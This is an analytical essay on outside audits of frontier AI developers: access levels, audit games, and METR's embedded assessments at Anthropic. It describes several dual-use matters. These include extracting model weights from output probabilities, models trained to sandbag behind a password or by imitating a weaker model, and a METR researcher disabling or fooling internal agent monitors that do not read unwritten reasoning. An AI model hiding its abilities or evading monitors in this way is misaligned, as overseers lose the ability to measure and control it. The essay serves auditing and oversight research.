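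In the pilot review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, because a company's statement that it found nothing concerning is more convincing if outsiders can see how carefully it looked. An evaluator could go further and ask for every incident from a few randomly chosen weeks, so that the developer would still supply the documents but would not choose which ones.

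## Testing through an API, and experiments on what deeper access adds

METR's reviewers learned about Anthropic's models largely by reading what the company had written. To observe a model's behavior directly, evaluators have to run it, usually through an application programming interface (API). An API receives text over the internet, passes it to the model and returns the reply. This is a form of structured access because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

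Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. The developer gives the evaluator an API account with access to the model and a limit on the number of requests. The evaluator builds a practice network on its own machines and writes a program, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to the model. Because the model's replies vary, the evaluator repeats each exercise many times and counts how often the model breaks in. The developer can log every request, which protects the model but also lets the developer see the test.

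An ordinary customer's account is a poor substitute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a public product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Testing a public product also comes too late to influence its release. Before a release, though, time is short. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is long enough to find obvious weaknesses but seldom long enough to design a new test or repair a broken one. If evaluators have longer access, the model may change so much during testing that they end up evaluating a version the company never releases.

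### What a developer can add to the interface

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, be refusing, or be hiding what it can do. Auditors often can't tell which from its replies alone, but developers can provide several things that help.

One is a set of early checkpoints, which an evaluator can use to look for the stage of training at which an ability or a bad habit appeared. If a checkpoint from before safety training gives instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen and the final model replies "I don't know", the knowledge is probably still in the final model. But a series of checkpoints also shows how quickly the developer's models are improving, which a competitor would like to know.

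A "helpful-only" model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use it to estimate the most harm somebody could do after getting past the safeguards. The developer can also switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and replies, so evaluators can tell how much of the protection comes from the filters and how much from the model. This kind of access raises the risk of misuse more than the risk of leakage. A malicious evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, could ask such a model for help with a real cyberattack.

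A model's raw chain of thought may reveal that it withheld an answer it had, or that it was following a dangerous line of reasoning. It is also useful to anyone training an imitation of the model, because it contains the steps as well as the result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues count raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it one access level higher.

Access to output probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries an evaluator needs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only replies needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who sees the probabilities may be able to read the 0.0001 probability from a single query if one word decides the answer. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies together the probabilities of each word given the words before it.

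An evaluator can use activations to train a probe, a small classifier for detecting a pattern inside the model, such as one that accompanies lying. Activations can also help an outsider work out parts of the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn that some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and activations, may be enough to reconstruct the weights. They add that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. A rule that only forbids sharing weights could therefore block harmless disclosures while allowing others that reveal the weights.

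Fine-tuning tests whether a model still has an ability that its safety training suppresses, since a small number of harmful examples can undo that training. The evaluator's training examples and successful techniques are also sensitive, because they show how to remove the safeguards.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues group these additions, along with information about the model, into three access levels. They suggest black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access and comprehensive information when, for example, the release decision depends on the audit. The proposal is sensible for releases, but it would miss research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

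### How probabilities gave away part of a model

Hurel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and others used output probabilities to steal part of a production language model. The attack exploits a weakness that comes from the model's linear algebra.

At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers *x*, which summarizes the text so far, by a matrix of weights *W*. The result, *z = Wx*, contains a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the model then converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 entries while *x* has only a few thousand, so all the lists of scores lie in a space with only as many dimensions as *x* has numbers. An outsider who collects enough lists can count the independent directions among them and so learn the model's width (the length of *x*), which is part of its secret architecture.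 The lists also determine *W*, up to an unknown change of coordinates. An API that returns only the few most likely words makes this harder, because the outsider has to piece each list together from many queries.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) documents how access to probabilities has since narrowed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, still returned up to 20 candidate words with their probabilities. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned probabilities. Hsiao gives no reasons for the changes. The 2024 attack may not fully explain them, because OpenAI and Google were still offering 20 candidates a year later.

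When an API restricts which probabilities it returns, auditors can run fewer tests. The main test in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) requires the probability that a model would produce a text chosen by the researchers, but some closed APIs give probabilities only for text the model itself generates. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers instead asked a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which they say is not equivalent to their main test. The other closed models they tried returned no usable probabilities.

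A developer can avoid this loss by giving probabilities to a handful of auditors, whose queries it logs, while still withholding them from its millions of customers. This could expose the model's width, but that is probably a minor risk when the auditors are vetted and their requests are limited.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Developers could more easily make such exceptions if they could see which kind of access creates which danger. Hurel and colleagues tried to set this out in a matrix for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings below are a selection, and a dash marks a combination they consider not applicable.

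| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering with the model | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
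| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. They give even plain prompting one high risk rating, since anyone who can query a model can look for ways around its safeguards.

The rows are too broad to settle the most interesting disputes. "Read the model's internals" covers both activations and weights, and its high rating for theft is based on someone copying the weights directly. That rating is little guide to the risk from an auditor who receives activations through an API and never has the file. Another row covers ordinary replies, raw reasoning and word scores, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to add raw reasoning. The ratings are expert judgements based on workshops and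 consultations with 39 people and on published research and incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, which does not cover access by regulators.

Most of the suggested precautions for an API take little effort. The developer can build an interface that does only what the agreed test requires, review query patterns, and set the credentials to expire automatically. The contract can forbid the evaluator from logging replies in a form suited to training a copy of the model.

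### The case against black-box audits

Most of the current debate about access goes back to a paper by Casper and colleagues. When they wrote it, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had been given only black-box access, sometimes with a little documentation. They argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit.

An auditor who finds a prompt that makes the model misbehave has shown that a failure exists, but finding none after a million prompts is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. There are vastly more possible prompts than that, and the dangerous ones may be unlike anything a person would write. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee safety. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

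Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient because an auditor can compute gradients, which indicate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, with full access, and then trying them on the closed ones.

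They also hope that internals can provide evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Sampling its answers can't rule this out. But if no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model has little information on which to base pandering. This argument is good but weaker in practice, because an auditor can only report that the classifiers it tried have failed. A capable model will also probably represent the user's politics for innocent reasons, in which case the test won't show whether it panders.

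Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see material outside the model, including code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. To protect the weights, they suggest that auditors could develop their analysis on a mock model they have full access to, then submit the analysis for the developer to run on the real one. They want someone to adjudicate when the developer thinks a request would give away too much, but they leave open who that would be.

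The paper shows that deeper access permits more kinds of test. It surveys methods but does not measure how much they improve an audit, and some of them may not work. Measuring the improvement requires a model with a hidden property that somebody already knows.

### Two audit games

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an audit game in which investigators looked for a hidden objective in a language model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that investigators with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to an API did not.

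This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference. The successful investigators had both the weights and the training data, and a hidden objective may leave traces in the data that a person can find by reading. If reading the data was what helped, a developer could give auditors a search tool for it and withhold the weights. To find out which kind of access mattered, the experiment would need another team with only the weights or only the training data.

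The game also could not measure how often auditors accuse an innocent model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a later game that could, with colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models for the final game. Two performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a kind of password, and three were innocent. A "blue team" of similar size had to say which were which.

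The red team made this difficult. It trained one sandbagger, code-named Cedar, to imitate a real but much weaker model, so that its mistakes looked unintentional. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the list of tools. Two of the models that weren't sandbagging had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or using many double negatives.

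The blue team had the weights from the start. In the first phase it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but it could not train the models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one model out of five correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the innocent models was sandbagging, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbagging models.

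In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers from a stronger model. It now identified Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after training on a single correct example, and correctly cleared one other model. But it became less suspicious of Oak, which it had previously got right. It ended with two of the five models right, still worse than chance.

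The three kinds of method failed differently:

- Black-box methods did worst. Reading transcripts and changing prompts had mostly worked in an easier practice game, but they could not distinguish a good imitation of a weak model from a weak model.
- Probes gave a correct warning about one sandbagger on many tasks. They also raised false alarms over the double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.
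- Training on one correct example of the task in question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, once the researchers had tried it on every relevant task after the game. Training on other tasks did not. Some innocent models improved as well, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

The last result is more useful to auditors than the score suggests. An auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it a little, test it again and use the higher figure, whether the model was sandbagging or merely needed an example. An auditor who wants to know whether the model can be trusted has to tell those two cases apart, and the game offers no reliable way to do that.

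The two phases differed in more than access level, since the team had more time in the second and could use what it had learned in the first. The team also ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking exercise, which would probably have exposed it. Taylor and colleagues stress that one blue team and ten models, counting the practice game, are too few for statistical conclusions. They add that models with a planted password may be easier to unlock than models that start sandbagging on their own. The red team was not allowed to train its models specifically to defeat probes, so a determined developer might hide sandbagging better.

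A developer could offer the most useful method, this kind of fine-tuning, through an API without handing over the weights, and keep the trained copy on its servers. The developer would see the evaluator's worked example, though, so the evaluator should withhold the rest of the test questions until the training is done.

### An exchange rate between access, data and computing

Auditors in these games had a fixed amount of time and a fixed set of tools. Goyal and colleagues ask more generally whether an auditor can make up for it with more queries or more computation if a developer refuses deeper access.

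The researchers describe an auditor's resources with three numbers. The access level *ℓ* is zero when the auditor sees only outputs. It rises as the auditor also sees scores or probabilities, and then internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The amount of data *n* is the number of queries or recorded exchanges. The amount of computing *p* is the size of the probe, a neural network that the auditor trains to do the audit. For each combination, they train probes and record the best performance achieved, *P(ℓ, n, p)*.

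Goyal and colleagues then draw level curves, which connect combinations of resources that give the same performance, like contour lines on a map. If a curve contains one point with high access and little data and another with low access and plenty of data, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If adding more of a resource never improves performance, that resource is useless for that audit. They measure the rate of exchange but prove no theorem about it, and *P* is only a lower bound, because a better probe might achieve more with the same resources.

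They tried this on three tasks, and the answer was different each time.

The first was fairness. The auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, |E[*f* | group 1] − E[*f* | group 0]|, across 1,650 small models built for the purpose. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

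In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no predictions, the probes scored about 0.5, however much data or computing they had. Access to the model's raw score improved the probes' result by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added another 0.06, and the first layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05. But the models were again very small, and the developer in the experiment didn't try to fake the internal layers.

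The third task, detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, is the closest to a frontier audit. The probe had to recognise replies in which a model had followed an instruction to deceive. Using the same measure, the average results were roughly as follows:

| | 100 recorded exchanges | 3,000 recorded exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

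A small sample with access to one internal layer slightly outperformed a sample 30 times as large without that access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was the exception among the four models, because deeper layers continued to help and extra data could make up for missing access.

The next test suggests that it is too early to conclude that one layer is all an auditor will ever need. When the researchers tried the same probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with every layer and the most data. The score was close to chance for lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure from a harmful context. More access and more data sometimes lowered the score, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know in advance which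 kind to expect. The probes in the sandbagging game had a similar problem.

These findings weaken the claim that auditors always need more access, because outputs were enough to assess fairness, though they were useless for assessing manipulation. An access rule that ignores what an audit is meant to find out will therefore give some auditors more access than they need and others too little. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent all audits, and that the experiment with large models used benchmark data and a single objective.

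The lie-detection experiment also suggests a compromise that the paper does not discuss. Handing over activations from near the output is risky because anyone with enough of the final lists *x* and the matching scores *z* can solve for *W*. But the probes used only an average of the activations over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could compute these numbers on its own servers and release nothing else, or run the auditor's probe there and release a single score per reply. The auditor would learn nearly as much about lying, and the developer would probably reveal much less about the model. The auditor would have to trust the developer's computation unless it ran in protected hardware.

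### What the interface leaves out

An auditor using an API can't be certain which model is answering. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) describes a way to check. The auditor sends a prompt to the API, generates eight replies to the same prompt with its own copy of the model, and bets on whether the two sources differ. If the bets keep winning, the API is not behaving like the copy. The method favors prompts that have exposed differences before, while still trying new ones. However, a version tuned to one kind of substitution never detected the change when the API instead gave the model's most common replies more often than it should. The method also requires a copy of the model, which the developer of a closed model refuses to provide.

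The problem is worse for anyone investigating an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check the assistant's logs, instructions and tool use. The model's developer can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and the developer may have updated the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that keeping a reliable record of which model version was running is an unsolved problem.

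Someone overseeing a company's internal use of AI is in the same position as the regulator. The API gives access only to the checkpoint the developer has supplied. Even if employees use that same checkpoint, neither its replies nor its weights show what work it has done inside the company or what other models the company has. The overseer can ask for a wider selection, including early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, but the developer still chooses which models to supply.

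API tests can help answer two of the seven questions. If a model fails at realistic research tasks even after fine-tuning, it is probably not speeding up the company's research much. Success is harder to interpret, because the company may not be using the model for such work. The developer could also connect its internal monitor to the auditor's account so that the auditor could measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. That would not show whether the same monitor is used on the agents employees run, or whether anyone reads its warnings.

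None of the experiments tested how much auditors gain from company records. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documentation and deployment logs. For internal use, this would be the more valuable study. Researchers could plant the traces of one misbehaving agent in a realistic set of logs, give teams different parts of the record, and see which teams find the agent.

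## Evaluators working inside Anthropic

An auditor with an API account can test a model but learns little about the company that uses it. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR more access in three stages. In March, one METR researcher tested some of the software that monitors the company's internal agents. From August to October, a small team studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access much like that of its own employees. Evaluators call this kind of arrangement an embedded assessment.

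### Three weeks against the monitors

Anthropic uses monitoring software to catch severe misbehaviour by its internal agents. An auditor can read how the software is meant to work, but testing how well it works requires someone to try to get past it. In March 2026 a METR researcher with access to internal systems spent three weeks at the company doing this, playing a misbehaving agent. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and report that it uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

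METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But it expected current models to find the monitors very hard to beat, because an AI agent usually works out its plans in text that a monitor can read. The monitors did not read the researcher's own notes and brainstorming, and METR says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had.

This is reassuring only if the agent writes its plan down and a monitor reads it. Otherwise, the agent is in much the same position as the researcher was. METR's reviews had raised doubts about both conditions, since a model may do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it out, and Anthropic was monitoring only a small part of Claude Code's activity.

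The exercise was also small, with one person testing a subset of the monitoring systems. That spring METR was assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which deals with "rogue deployments", AI agents that run without the permission of the people responsible for them. Only Anthropic's monitors were tested this way from the inside in that round, so the results could not show whether they were better or worse than those of the other three companies.

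### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

The second assessment took more work. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team at Anthropic did the work of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six person-months, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for analysing data.

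According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team reviewed training compute, staffing figures, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models. The team did not run the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but overall it gave METR more than METR had expected.

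METR published the results in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main yardstick was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly scores rose in two periods:

*speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)*

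A ratio of 2 would mean that Anthropic's models now make two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. METR calculated the ratio in several ways and then made an overall judgement:

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

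METR needed a date to place each model on the timeline. For unreleased models, which have no release date, it could use the day when most Anthropic employees got access. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-time jump, which someone with data only on public launches could not have seen.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When a model goes from 90% to 95% on a benchmark, the gain may be small or large, depending on how hard the last few tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which of them is right. The problem is getting worse because models now score close to the maximum on more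 and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

A slow baseline would have a similar effect, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's normal pace was actually 13 points a year, the ratio would be just under 1.5.

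Most of the team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, based on the index and on internal evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. AP (2026) omitted that qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's effort.

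### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The index can show that progress sped up but not why. Based on internal records, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

On the simplest reading, this 80% is a share of the extra speed. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. METR calls the judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

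Employees also answered informal emoji polls on the company's internal chat, estimating on average that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work roughly twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, overall progress could have only doubled, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and the result may be useless.

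Public figures leave a similar gap. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more a researcher could get done with coding agents. If a line of code was worth as much as before, every economic model Kwa tried gave a factor above two. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. An outsider could therefore use public figures to reach an estimate near METR's, but it would measure researchers' output rather than the models' progress, and would depend on an assumption about code that the outsider couldn't check.

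METR found that AI mainly helps people do research. It does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may matter more to an overseer than whether the present figure is 1.5 or 2.

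### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had made its own estimate in the August risk report. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

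METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That is surely right, because although the public wording was consistent with the private estimate, it was equally consistent with a factor of 1.3, and readers could not tell that the company's own number was almost two.

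Anthropic and METR measured slightly different things. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared the pace of the work with how fast it would go without AI, while METR's index compares the present with the recent past. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without the added help from AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. That added help therefore made the work about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). Researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the full effect of AI is probably larger. METR's central figures therefore neither refute nor confirm Anthropic's public statement.

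METR published its review of this part of the risk report alongside the speed assessment. In May, METR (2026) had found the previous report's evidence inadequate, but this time it had extensive internal data. It accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. If models improve at twice the old pace, that delay equals nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. Careful work takes time and METR's team was small, but the delay limits the review's usefulness as an early warning.

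### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the speed assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on redacted information.

A table in the assessment describes the important evidence that METR saw but could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

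Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason METR recorded without endorsing. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to speed up their own research. The concern about speeding up rivals is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because someone who worries that AI research is already moving too fast should not want one company's best methods handed to all the others. It is most convincing for the details of bottlenecks, which could show a rival where to put its effort, and less obviously convincing for an overall rate of algorithmic progress, which need not reveal any particular method.

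Readers can follow the published analyses of the index and see how much the result depends on the assumptions. They can't see all the evidence that led most of the team to choose 2 when several analyses gave lower values, or assess the basis for the 80%. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, according to METR "much more than would be ideal".

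Cotra objects in general to relying on opaque judgement, because the field can't develop safety standards that way. Anthropic could partly meet this objection without publishing anything more by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator who has not seen METR's conclusion. A second estimate of about 2 would give outsiders more reason to believe the figure, while an estimate of 1.3 would at least show them how much the result depended on the evaluator.

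METR also disclosed problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

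### The terms announced in October

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed outside evaluators who would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR and said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

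EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The fullest account of the terms among the news reports is Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian article that quotes the company at length:

- **Equipment and workspace.** The team gets Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what the company's own risk assessors use.
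- **Staff.** Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- **Publication.** METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them.
- **Redaction.** Anthropic can demand the removal of information only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Its examples are customer data, material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and information about model architecture.
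- **Comment.** METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they hide.

These terms are clearly better than the earlier ones. METR had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before the announcement, so Anthropic could have blocked the review they published five days later. The right to comment on redactions is especially useful, because a company that removes an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential now risks METR saying so. But METR has to be willing to use the right, and it has already acknowledged that it could lose access by doing so.

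The November speed assessment did not follow the narrow redaction rule, since Anthropic could remove anything non-public from it. That work began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next METR publication will be a better test of the October terms. Redactions for lawyer-client confidentiality are worth watching because a company's lawyers often direct the investigation of a serious incident, and an overseer may badly want to see the records of that investigation.

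OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. However, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the company's November agreements with four assessors fall short of employee-level access.

### Why working on site can be safer

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, mainly from the research organisation GovAI, argue that for some purposes it is safer for a developer to have auditors on its premises than to give them remote access. To give a remote evaluator sensitive access, a developer has to open a route into its systems from an outside network, and prompts, results and notes then accumulate on the evaluator's computers. An evaluator on the premises can use the developer's machines, behind the developer's physical and digital security, and leave the material there.

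METR's experience illustrates the problem with remote access. In March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys and used up a lot of credit. The key worked only for public models, but losing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much worse. In May other attackers probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

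The GovAI paper acknowledges a drawback of on-site work, which is that evaluators can learn things they did not come to find out. An evaluator checking the monitors may overhear a conversation about the next training run or see a chart on somebody's screen. A developer therefore has good reason to prefer on-site evaluators if it mainly fears theft of its weights, but may not if its main concern is keeping its methods secret.

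The developer can protect its secrets with some of the same precautions used for an evaluator with several clients: narrow permissions, a workplace away from unrelated projects, and a cooling-off period before joining a competitor. For on-site work, it can also vet the evaluators, require them to work only on company devices, limit what they take off site, and log what they open so that it can investigate a suspected leak.

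Narrow permissions (called "least privilege" in security) conflict with the purpose of the visit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, partly so that they can follow up surprises. An evaluator with permission to see only the monitoring system can't trace a strange log entry into the training code. They propose that the developer provide any further information evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must tell them. Evaluators can then start with narrow permissions and get wider ones as needed, and every refusal leaves a record.

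Logs also show the developer what the evaluators are interested in. A manager who sees that METR has opened the files on one incident can prepare everyone involved before the interviews. The developer could avoid this by letting only its security staff read the logs.

Cooling-off periods usually protect a developer's secrets from its rivals, but the job offer to a METR team member suggests a second use. Evaluators who hope to be hired by the company they are assessing have a reason to be lenient, and making them wait before joining it would weaken that incentive.

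### Examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also cite banking, along with nuclear power, meat production and several other industries where inspectors work on site. The American rules for banks and nuclear plants give the government more power than Anthropic's arrangement does.

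Federal law lets a national bank examiner examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The rules for nuclear power plants are even closer to "employee-like access". A plant's operator must give government inspectors free office space, and a resident inspector must get immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, subject to the usual security and safety checks. The operator must also ensure that its staff do not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

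METR has a desk inside Anthropic and roughly the access a bank examiner has, but it can't put anyone under oath. Gyges complains that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and here the comparison with banking does fail, because a bank cannot end its supervision when it dislikes the findings.

The difference also affects how much secrecy is acceptable in an assessment. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, and the public accepts this because the regulator can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it publishes and how Anthropic chooses to respond. Each redaction therefore weakens METR's influence more than it would weaken a regulator's.

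The GovAI paper proposes some substitutes for legal power. The assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A named senior employee should be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government body if the others fail to deal with them. Until a government has that role, however, concerns can be escalated only to people appointed by the company or under its own governance rules.

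### Is access evidence?

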